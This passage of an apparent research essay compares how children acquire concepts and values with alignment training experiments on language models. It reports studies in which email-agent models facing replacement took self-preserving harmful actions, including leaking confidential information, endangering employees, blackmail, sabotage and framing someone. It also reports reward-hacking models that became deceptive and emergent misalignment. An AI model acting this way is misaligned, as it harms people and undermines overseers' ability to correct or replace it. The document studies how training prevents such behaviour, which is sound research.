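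If general learning explains infants' early abilities, rewards would begin while the basic concepts were still forming, and might help to form them. In *Action Experience Alters 3-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Others' Actions* (Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, 2005), infants wore sticky mittens that let them pick up toys. Those who played with the mittens before watching a person reach for a toy treated the reach as aimed at that toy, but those who watched first did not. The order of the two experiences changed what the infants understood, and the experience that helped was one in which they got the toys they reached for.

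Getting the toy may not have been what mattered, since the mittens also gave the infants more to see and feel. The video models don't help to settle this, because they learned by prediction and received no reward. They fit Pope and Turner's account, in which prediction supplies the concepts, at least as well as they fit the view that reward builds them.

On either account, a child receives several years of rewards before she can represent exactly seven of anything. A language model, by contrast, can use most human concepts before its first reward. We can therefore learn from children how values form while concepts are still developing, but not how they form when almost all the concepts come first.

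## Whether having a concept is enough to care about it

A learner may need a concept in order to value the thing it refers to, yet have the concept for years without caring about that thing. A language model can use the concept of honesty before its first reward, but this doesn't show that it values honesty, since an accomplished liar can use the concept too. The monkeys that learned from films to fear toy snakes never learned to fear flowers, though they could recognise them perfectly well, and infants seem to notice helping before they reliably favour helpers. Philosophers have argued mainly about whether the concept is needed. Evidence on whether it is enough comes from children and from people with psychopathy.

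### Wanting what one does not yet understand

People act to get what they want, they feel pleased when they get it, and they learn from getting it. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that only the link with learning is essential to desire. The other two can be missing, as when someone wants last night's match to have gone well, which no action can now affect. On Schroeder's account, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward. He means that perceiving the thing, or thinking that it has come about, tends to set off the brain's reward signal, whether or not the person thinks of it as a reward.

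A desire includes a representation of the thing desired. A baby who can taste sweetness can desire it, because a perceptual representation is enough, but she can't desire fairness until she can represent it. Even then, she may not desire it, because the representation may have no connection to the reward signal.

Schroeder's account makes the concept necessary for desire more or less by definition. This is of limited help to trainers, because the account allows reward to build the representation and its connection to the learning signal at the same time. The account also has the odd consequence that a network would have no desires once its training ends, however persistently it pursued diamonds, because nothing in it would produce a learning signal any more. Defining a value as a learned influence on decisions avoids that result.

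Agnes Callard, another philosopher, describes people who seem to value something before they grasp it. The main case in *Aspiration* (2018) is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music but can't yet hear what is good about a symphony. When she starts to doze off, she may keep herself listening by thinking of her grade or promising herself chocolate at the end. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she has yet to acquire. The chocolate appeals to what she already cares about, but she uses it to become someone who listens for the music's sake. As she learns to hear more in the music, she cares about it more, which makes her listen more closely.

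If Callard is right, the student could not have learned the full concept of musical value first and come to value it afterwards. But she starts with a rough concept. She knows which recordings count as classical music, and she believes there is something in them worth hearing. Her rough concept is like the number words in Carey's account, which a child can recite before she knows what they mean. Schroeder could say that the student already desires to become a music lover, which she can represent well enough. So Callard's case counts against the idea that a learner needs a finished concept before she can form a value, but not against the weaker idea that she needs a placeholder.

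Whether the placeholder leads to the intended value depends on what else is active when the student gets the chocolate. If she is following a melody as it returns in a different key, the reward may strengthen that kind of listening, but if she is only sitting still, it may teach her to sit through concerts.

### Thick concepts

Some concepts may be impossible to teach without also teaching the value they carry. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as cruelty, courage and treachery "thick" because they both describe and evaluate an act. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, since calling an act wrong gives very little information about what happened.

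Suppose trainers try to teach "cruel" without any evaluation, by defining it as knowingly causing pain. That definition includes dentists and leaves out a parent who refuses to speak to a child for a week. Adding "without good reason" excludes the dentists, but a learner has to evaluate reasons to apply it. John McDowell argued in 1981 that this problem is general. The acts that people call cruel may have nothing in common that one could describe without mentioning what is bad about them. If so, an outsider who memorised a thousand examples would not know how to classify the next one unless he had some understanding of what people who use the word object to. Some philosophers go further and hold that he must object to it too.

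Williams thought that an anthropologist can learn to use a community's word for a kind of sacrilege, and predict how its members will apply it to new cases, by imagining their point of view without adopting it. Other philosophers doubt that the evaluation is part of the concept at all. Pekka Väyrynen points out in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that people who think there is nothing wrong with lewdness still understand the word "lewd" and can recognise a lewd joke.

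The anthropologist seems to me the harder case to reconcile with the stronger view, as long as he really can handle new examples. But he does this by representing what other people value, so even he has to learn about values, though his own don't have to change. A language model that learned to apply "cruel" from text would be in much the same position, since the people who wrote the text mostly disapproved of cruelty.

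The dispute affects the order in which trainers can teach concepts and values. If nobody can master a thick concept like "cruel" without sharing the evaluation it carries, trainers can't teach the concept first and decide later how the learner should feel about it. They also wouldn't need to teach the value separately, because any learner that had mastered the concept would already care.

### Four stickers

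Fairness is arguably a thick concept, and most three-year-olds know something about it. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) tested 102 children aged three to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child received four scented stickers, which children of these ages like very much. The researchers chose four so that even the youngest could picture an equal split without much counting.

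One group could share any number of stickers with a child who would visit the museum later. Another group only said how many they *should* share. In a second study, 59 other children predicted how many they *would* share. The averages were:

| Age | Said they should share | Predicted they would share | Actually shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

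At every age, children thought they should share about half. Only the oldest came close to doing it.

The younger children gave similar answers about what they and another child should do, so they weren't holding others to a higher standard. They weren't cynical about others either, since the three- and four-year-olds guessed that another child had left them 2.82 stickers on average, though this may have been wishful thinking.

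Weak willpower is the obvious remaining explanation, and Smith and colleagues tested it in two ways. First, they had children play a game in which they had to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun and "day" when they saw the moon. Children who did better also shared somewhat more, but this was because they were older, and the score barely predicted sharing once the researchers accounted for age. Second, they asked children to predict how much they would share. Children who intend to share equally but give in to temptation should predict that they will share equally, but the younger children correctly predicted that they wouldn't.

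Children's explanations of why they had just shared, or not shared, did change with age. Among children whose explanations the researchers could classify, 20% of three- and four-year-olds mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 81% of seven- and eight-year-olds. The researchers conclude that children learn the norm early and give it more weight as they grow, though they accept that the children may have made up their explanations afterwards.

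The gap isn't limited to stickers. *The Developmental Origins of Fairness* (2014), by Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and Felix Warneken, reviewed research on it and called it the knowledge–behaviour gap. In an earlier experiment by Blake and McAuliffe, children could accept or reject an offer of sweets for themselves and another child. Younger children rejected offers that gave them less than the other child but accepted offers that gave them more. Eight-year-olds often rejected both kinds of unequal offer, so that neither child got anything, which showed that they would give up sweets for the sake of fairness.

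Fairness already affects what three-year-olds do when they give up nothing by being fair. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study across several cultures in which children of that age usually divided things equally between two dolls. Suppose a child's concern for fairness starts at zero on her third birthday and grows by 0.2 a year, while keeping two extra stickers is worth 1 to her. She will divide sweets fairly between dolls almost at once, but she won't split her own stickers until she is eight. An experimenter who tested only whether she shared her own stickers would wrongly report a five-year gap between the concept and the value.

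The sticker experiments show that knowing a norm isn't enough to make a child follow it when that means giving up stickers. They don't show a period in which the child has the concept and doesn't care at all. They also compare different children at each age, and they asked one group how much they should share and measured how much another group shared.

### Fear of death

Turner used death as his example of a concept that genes can't locate. If fear of death has to attach to a learned concept, we might expect the fear to grow as children come to understand death.

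Psychologists usually divide a mature concept of death into five parts. Death is inevitable, it comes to all living things, it is irreversible, it ends bodily and mental functions, and it happens because the body breaks down. Hopkins (2014), in *The Development of Children's Understanding of Death*, interviewed 92 British children aged 4 to 11. The four- and five-year-olds understood irreversibility first and had begun to grasp some of the other parts. Most of the older children understood all five to some degree, and the bodily causes of death came last. These ages are earlier than those found by Maria Nagy, who interviewed 378 children in the 1940s and reported that those under five thought of death as a departure or a kind of sleep.

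The 10- and 11-year-olds in Hopkins's study were more likely to say that death isn't final, and gave an afterlife as the reason. They had added a religious idea of death to the biological one, and could reason with either.

Slaughter and Griffiths (2007), in *Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children*, interviewed 90 children aged four to eight about their understanding of death and their fear of it, and asked parents how anxious the children were in general. Children with a more mature concept of death were *less* afraid of it, even after the researchers controlled for age and general anxiety.

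We would expect the opposite if fear simply grew along with the concept. One explanation is that young children fear whatever they take death to be. A child who thinks of death as going away may be afraid of being lonely and unable to come home. When she learns that the dead don't feel anything, she no longer has a reason for that fear. Her value would then have changed because her concept did, without any new reward or punishment, much as Byrnes worries that an AI's values might shift as it learns more.

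The causation could also run the other way, with frightened children avoiding the subject and so learning less about it. Or calm parents may both explain death more clearly and raise less fearful children. The study interviewed each child only once, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't show when the fear began, because children usually understand something about death by four. But it is fairly strong evidence that a better concept of something bad doesn't automatically make a child more afraid of it.

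### Knowing that an act is wrong

Adults with psychopathy seem to be the clearest example of people who have moral concepts but don't care about them. Psychopathy is a group of traits including superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians have long suspected that people with these traits lack a moral sense, but it has been hard to tell whether they don't understand right and wrong or don't care.

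In one widely used test, people have to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant would be fine if the owner allowed it, but hitting the waiter would still be wrong. Children as young as three can make this kind of distinction. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair found that offenders with psychopathy did not reliably make it. Surprisingly, they said that breaking *any* of the rules would be wrong, even with permission. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed.

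To remove that incentive, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but IQ and some individual psychopathic traits did.

Moral dilemmas give a similar result. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. All three groups were more willing to kill one person to save several by flipping a switch than by pushing someone off a bridge, and their answers did not differ significantly. With only 14 men in the psychopathy group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also asked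 "Would you do it?", which is more about choice than about right and wrong.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) supports the same conclusion with much more data, combining 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning, so differences in psychopathy account for less than 3% of the variation in either. In a separate analysis of questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant, they found preliminary signs that psychopathic people have different priorities. Some of the studies they describe found less concern about harm and fairness. This is roughly what we would expect if psychopathic people have the concepts but give them less weight.

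The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that people with psychopathy have moral concepts in the relevant sense. In *Psychopaths and Blame* (2013), he argues that the forced-choice test changed the question from what prisoners thought was wrong to what most people would think was wrong, and that anyone clever enough to notice how others use moral words can answer the second question. An anthropologist can know which acts a community condemns without believing that any of them are wrong. Levy predicts that people with psychopathy would deny that some moral rules bind them at all if they were asked the right questions and had nothing to gain by making a good impression.

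*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study of this distinction. Some participants judged whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others judged whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is associated with differences in both kinds of judgment, so neither ignorance nor indifference seems to be the whole explanation.

The gap in understanding may also be too narrow for most tests to detect. The standard dilemmas are mostly about physical harm, and people can reason about a broken leg without much feeling. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* tested fear and physical harm separately, and found that people with more psychopathic traits judged acts that frighten others differently from people with fewer. It proposes that they never learned to avoid causing distress because other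 people's distress doesn't affect them as it affects most children. In this report's terms, a weak inborn training signal kept the value from forming, and perhaps part of the concept as well.

How much this tells us depends on what counts as having the concept of a moral wrong. If being able to use the concept in prediction is enough, then people with psychopathy have it, and having it isn't sufficient for caring. If having it requires believing that the act is wrong, as Levy thinks, then they may not have it, and we still don't know whether the concept is sufficient for caring. The first standard matters more to an engineer, because pretraining teaches prediction.

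### Carrying a caregiver's rewards

Most children come to care about fairness, and adults' approval is one plausible reason. But approval stops when the adult leaves the room. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated this problem with a learner on a five-by-five grid with obstacles and one green square. A simulated caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. Each attempt to move forward reduced the learner's reward by 0.045.

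With the caregiver present, a four-move route to the green square earned 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. After the caregiver left at 6,000 rounds, the same route earned −0.18, and the learner soon stopped going to the square because nothing had made it care about the square itself.

The researchers then gave the learner a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state of the grid and the learner's action. After the caregiver left, this network's predictions took the place of the missing rewards:

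total reward = cost of moving + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

Here P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After its caregiver left, this learner kept going to the green square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training on grids with one obstacle, it improved on grids with five, using only its own predictions. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner only when another character reached the green square, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way first. The learner kept helping when nobody was there to approve.

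The learner needs a good enough representation of what the caregiver is rewarding to recognise it in new places. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predicting network on a twelfth of the data, its predictions were inconsistent. The learner found it could collect predicted reward by going in loops, and its internal reward rose while it reached the green square less often. They also point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the learner when it moves the boulder. This simple learner would then come to value moving boulders. To learn to value helping, it would need to work out that the caregiver approved of moving the boulder as a means to an end, which takes some idea of what the caregiver wants.

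The model is relevant to both questions but settles neither. Its predicting network started without a concept of the green square and learned to recognise one through the caregiver's rewards, so the concept and the value formed together, somewhat as they do in Callard's music student. The last term of the formula turns every prediction of approval into a reward, but the researchers put that term in by hand. A person can know exactly what his mother would approve of and not care, and Levy's description of psychopathy fits a learner that has the predicting network without the last term.

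### Dating the concept and the value

Better evidence would come from following the same few hundred children from the age of two and a half to eight. Every three months, researchers would test whether each child can tell equal from unequal shares and predict how others will react to them. They would also observe how the child shares in private, varying how much the child has to give up, starting with a division between two dolls in which the child gives up nothing. Researchers could then record when each child first understood the concept and when the child first showed signs of the value.

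If the concept is necessary, hardly any child should show the value first, apart from measurement errors. If it is also sufficient, nearly every child should begin to choose fairly when this requires no sacrifice, within a visit or two of showing the concept. A long and variable delay would mean that something else has to happen, such as praise, quarrels or receiving an unfair share. If Callard's account fits children, the concept and the value should develop together, with gains in either one predicting later gains in the other.

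The researchers would need to vary how much a child has to give up, because otherwise they would again confuse a weak value with a missing one. The tests would also need to be about equally hard. If a child can pass the concept test by pointing but has to give up stickers to pass the value test, the concept will appear to come first whether or not it does.

Dates alone can't show that the concept causes the value, since both might depend on something else, such as starting school. To test for causation, researchers would have to teach the concept early to half of the children, chosen at random. This looks feasible for the concept of death, since Virginia Slaughter and Michelle Lyons reported in 2003 that teaching preschoolers how the body keeps itself alive improved their understanding of death. A study that taught the same lesson to a random half of the children and then measured the fear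 of both groups every few months would show whether the lesson makes children less afraid or whether calmer children were readier to learn.

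## Whether teaching a language model the reasons first changes the values it learns

Researchers can train two copies of a language model on different documents, then train both on the same examples. If the copies end up with different values, and repeated runs give the same result, the documents must have caused the difference. Nobody could run this experiment on children, because they don't start out identical and can't be given exactly the same upbringing.

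Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer's models should behave. Developers usually teach the spec by fine-tuning a model on conversations in which an assistant follows it. Before this fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained the model to predict a large, varied set of AI-written documents that discuss what the spec requires and why.

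### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

The researchers wrote two specs for an assistant with particular tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one spec, the assistant has these tastes because it likes things that are cheap and easy to get. In the other, it has them because it likes American things. The researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

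The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas that the fine-tuning hadn't covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. Other copies, trained on the documents and some general instruction data but not on the conversations about cheese, generalised less well than those trained on both the documents and the conversations.

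The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, much as every rewarded approach in the robot's room was consistent with both "diamond" and "shiny". The value the model learned therefore had to depend on something else, in this case the documents.

### What the documents taught

Llama's pretraining had covered prices and America at length, so both concepts were available before the experiment began, as most rival concepts are in a pretrained model. The documents added a link between affordability and a preference for cream cheese, but they can't have supplied the concept of affordability itself.

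Williams's rule suggests how a link could matter. Fine-tuning on examples changes the weights much as that rule does when every example earns a reward of 1. Suppose a model starts out undecided, learns at a rate of 0.1, and chooses a cream cheese based on two inputs, "affordable" and "American". If both inputs are fully active, one example raises each weight by 0.05, as in the robot's room. But if the documents have made "affordable" fully active in conversations about cheese while "American" has an activity of only 0.2, the weights rise by 0.05 and 0.01. When the model later compares a cheap foreign bicycle with an expensive American one, it is more likely to choose the cheap one. Turner meant the label under each diamond to work the same way.

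On this explanation, the documents have to come first because they affect which concept is active when the credit arrives. Another explanation is that the documents describe a character, an assistant that likes cream cheese because it cares about affordability, and the cheese conversations make the model take on the whole character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) expected something similar when they gave Anthropic's Claude models documents about Claude's intended character. If so, the order might not matter. A model that already preferred cream cheese could learn afterwards that assistants with this taste care about affordability, and start to choose cheap bicycles too.

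Reversing the order would help separate the two explanations. In their summary of the study, Li and colleagues mention no run in which the documents came after the cheese conversations or were mixed in with them. The experiment therefore shows that the documents change what the model learns from the conversations, but not that they have to come first.

A proper test would train three groups of models, giving them the documents before the cheese conversations, after them, or mixed in with them. All three groups would then need the same final training, as in the robot test proposed earlier.

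### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and reads in its messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential information or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were short exchanges with a user, without email or other tools, so the test was very different from the training.

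The comparison method, based on a technique called deliberative alignment, fine-tuned the models on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents. The average rates of harmful action were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

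The documents alone also did much worse than the combination. Documents followed by fine-tuning on conversations without written reasoning still did better than fine-tuning with reasoning but no documents. The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, fine-tuning with reasoning had already removed most of the harmful behaviour, and adding the documents roughly halved what was left.

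The team then varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning, and a tenth as many with it. These comparisons don't count the training on the documents. At the largest scale, Qwen3 models fine-tuned with reasoning did nearly as well without the documents as with them, because both had almost stopped taking harmful actions. A harder test might show a difference, but on this one the documents mostly reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed.

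Both Qwen models had been through instruction training before they were trained on the documents. The reasons therefore came before the alignment conversations but after the models had learned much about being an assistant.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the reasons themselves helped, or just the extra detail. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into enough narrower ones to match the second in length. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the short one. The explanations helped more than the extra rules with one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations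 and to 2% with extra rules. So the reasons seem to have helped beyond the detail they added.

### Repeating the experiments

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models, though some of the original data and scoring code weren't public. They pointed out that documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever talked about cheese. To show that the documents change what the model learns *from the cheese*, the two stages together have to do more than the sum of their separate effects. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, this means that

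T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Suppose a model chooses the cheaper item 40% of the time with neither stage, 45% with only the cheese stage, 50% with only the documents stage and 70% with both. The cheese stage alone adds 5 points and the documents stage alone adds 10, so we would expect 55% with both if the effects added up. The other 15 points come from combining the two stages.

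Baines and colleagues calculated this quantity for both values in all six models. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and the other five could be due to chance. Llama showed the largest effect for American values and none for affordability. In three models, the American documents produced stronger pro-American opinions without the cheese conversations than with them. The effect is clearly less dependable than the first experiment suggested, but these are single runs, so they don't refute the original finding.

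The replacement test held up better. In Baines and colleagues' own training runs, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 6% of the time with the documents and 44% without. They then replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that opposed the spec. Replacing 2% of the answers raised the rates to 31% with the documents and 65% without. At 20%, the model with the documents was back to 67%, its rate before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the answers opposed the spec.

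The same team invented a task in which a dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a fictional charter that shares out the work according to skill, recent workload and other factors. A model couldn't have learned this charter in pretraining, so the documents had to teach its rules as well as supply a link. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about charter-following dispatchers, profit-seeking dispatchers or unrelated subjects. They then trained every copy on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice.

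When the two policies later conflicted, the copy with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The copy with unrelated documents followed the charter 37% of the time. This effect is much larger than most in the cheese reruns.

But the researchers reversed this result by changing only 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew in a case where the charter required another. The copy trained on the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the copy trained on unrelated documents. Like the glass in the robot's room, the changed examples separated the two explanations of the reward, and the model's earlier training then had little effect. The model could still recite the charter and still said that it preferred following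 rules to making a profit, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

The documents also worked partly by example. About half of them applied the charter to a particular case to reach a decision. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the full set of documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%. When the researchers replaced the worked cases with an equal amount of general description of the charter and its purpose, charter-following rose only to 37%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the worked cases.

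In these experiments the models learned to choose crews by copying examples. When Baines and colleagues instead rewarded a model for the right choices, using cases where both policies agreed, the charter documents raised charter-following by only about 8 percentage points, and the model usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that wrote out its reasoning often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, and sometimes quoted it, but then chose the cheapest crew. It isn't clear whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, a model could have the concept, and even use it in its reasoning, without reward reinforcing it.

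Under the simple learning rules described earlier, two learners with different histories would never converge if they saw only examples that fitted both values. In jbostock's *Dispatch Coin/Charter model lineage*, a public release of models trained on an early version of the dispatch task, two copies of Gemma 3 12B nearly converged on such examples. One copy was first trained on charter documents and the other on profit documents, about 4 million tokens each. Both were then trained repeatedly on the same 2,048 ambiguous examples. After one pass, the charter-trained copy followed the charter in 35% of conflicts and the other copy in 13%. After 32 passes, the figures were 57% and 54%.

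By then neither copy was following either policy consistently. Both applied the charter's rules about whose turn it was in over 75% of the relevant conflicts, but its rules about which crews were qualified in only about a third. They seem to have learned a mixture of rules that fitted the examples, which replaced whatever each had started with. Each history had only one run, so we can't compare the gap with the usual difference between runs. Still, this is evidence that early lessons can't be relied on to last, even when later training doesn't contradict them.

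### Traits for Gemini

Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026 to see whether it would work on a commercial model. They started with a short list of traits they wanted the model to have. They used it to produce conversations in which an assistant displayed the traits, and documents such as forum threads, emails and research papers set in a world where Gemini already had them.

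They tested the models in situations far from the training conversations. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model played a client who tried to get it to confirm a delusion. In others, Gemini worked as an agent under pressure to break rules, or talked for five turns with an auditor that was trying to make it violate a trait. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four tests, though in some cases only mildly. Training on the documents improved results on most of them, and often added to the effect of the conversations.

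The team got poor results from the documents for many weeks, and at first the documents often damaged the model's general abilities. When they began to work, the model could list the traits before it reliably showed them, much like the three-year-olds who knew they should share their stickers but kept them. This gap is a practical reason not to treat a model's answers about its values as a measure of those values.

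Models sometimes apply a trained trait too broadly. The researchers once tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" They suggest that if nearly every example calls for a trait, the model can do well by always showing it, without learning when it applies. The robot that never saw glass had the same problem. McDougall and colleagues don't report whether the traits survived further training.

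### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose concern for animals, a value that developers rarely train for, which made its effects easier to separate from those of ordinary safety training. They generated about 2,700 documents, such as policy memos and institutional reports, in which organisations that considered animal welfare got better results. Many of the documents included the claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other creatures, but none contained an instruction to care about animals.

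A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on these documents scored 76.8% on 26 new questions about animals, such as one on the welfare of an unfamiliar deep-sea creature. Another, trained on questions and compassionate answers, scored 40.4%. A separate AI model graded the answers. Training on the documents also increased the model's concern for people, whom the documents didn't mention.

However, the first model trained on documents containing 5.12 million tokens about compassion, while the other learned from only 0.19 million, because standard fine-tuning trains only on the assistant's answers. This roughly 27-fold difference alone might explain much of the gap. Both models also started from an instruction-trained version of Llama.

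The advantage didn't last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found scores of 47.9% and 41.7% after some ordinary fine-tuning that had nothing to do with animals, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000 examples of it. A loss of compassion is only part of the explanation, because the model trained on questions and answers had gained about 11 points since the start. Ordinary training seems to have moved both models towards a similar level.

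Documents that connected compassion with being a good AI assistant had more effect than documents about animal welfare that didn't mention AI. As with the cheese, the model already had the concepts, and linking them helped. Here the link was between compassion and the character the model plays. But the documents justified compassion mainly by its results, such as greater efficiency. A model that had absorbed this reason might care less about animals whenever compassion made those results worse.

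### Giving the reasons along with the actions

A developer can also put the reasons into the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in tests much like the one about replacement. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant refused to take such actions in nearly the same situations, but the average rate of harmful action fell only from 22% to 15%.

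The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons. They removed the instructions before training, leaving only the reasoning and the decision. The rate fell to about 3%. Since the assistant refused in both sets of transcripts, the refusals can't explain the difference.

The team got a similar improvement from only 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character. Without that rewriting, the rate of harmful action was 19%. The quality of the advice evidently mattered a great deal, but it is hard to tell how much of that quality came from the reasons.

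Documents about Claude's intended character also helped. Combined with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, they reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. This result is more hopeful than that of the dispatch task, where reward mostly overrode the charter. But Anthropic rewarded the model for avoiding harm, which the documents also encouraged.

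The transcripts gave the reasons at the same time as the actions, so they support teaching reasons but are not evidence for or against teaching them first. Developers have taken up the broader idea of teaching reasons. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains why the model should behave in certain ways. In October 2026, when OpenAI updated its Model Spec, it said it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

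### What a trained act means to the model

If reasons affect how good behaviour generalises, they should also affect how bad behaviour generalises. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

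Anthropic reported in 2025 that some models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became deceptive and uncooperative in other situations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider effect, even though the model still cheated. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

The act was roughly the same in both cases, but the context changed what it implied about the model. Writing unsafe code for an unsuspecting customer fits the concept of a malicious assistant, while writing it for a teacher fits the concept of a helpful one. Training can strengthen whichever concept is active, which can then influence unrelated decisions. These wider effects aren't always predictable, even when the values being trained are good. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*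 (2026) cites a study in which training on a range of beneficial values made models more sycophantic.

Inoculation prompts rely on concepts the model already has. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites earlier work showing that meaningless prompts don't work very well. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether they could give a prompt its meaning beforehand. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter base model, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which the new token named a kind of quarantine mode. AI systems in the documents behaved badly in this mode, for the sake of safety research, and behaved well the rest of the time.

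Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with a prompt saying that it was in quarantine mode. When they tested it without the prompt, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time and misbehaved in 17% of broader tests. For a model that had the same prompts but not the documents, the rates were 49% and 41%. The model that had the documents still learned from its fine-tuning. When the dangerous advice was in German or Shakespearean English, it picked up the style and used it elsewhere.

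O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for dangerous advice. Without the documents, the model misbehaved almost all the time on every kind of test. With a mixed set of documents covering several kinds of bad behaviour, it behaved well outside quarantine mode in every run. The rewards were the same, but the earlier lesson changed how far their effects spread. This is probably the closest experiment so far to teaching a concept before reward and then measuring what the reward does.

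The result is fragile, though. The method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the fine-tuned model behave worse. It also misbehaved more when an ordinary prompt resembled the training prompt. Telling it in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", without the special token, raised its rate of harmful advice from 21% to 51%.

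O'Brien and colleagues also didn't try giving the documents after the dangerous advice, but they did compare them with ordinary inoculation prompting, using a prompt that openly described the model as a harmful assistant. After fine-tuning on the same advice, the model trained with this prompt gave less harmful advice than the model trained with the special documents, and did about as well on the broader tests. When they trained with reward instead, the documents worked more consistently if the model was learning only to give dangerous advice, but the prompt worked better if the model was also learning to follow formatting instructions. The prompt needed no earlier lesson because pretraining had already taught the model what a harmful assistant is. For a concept like that, trainers may be able to get most of the benefit by making it active during training, without changing the order of the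 lessons.

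## Whether the stage of training matters, and whether the effect lasts

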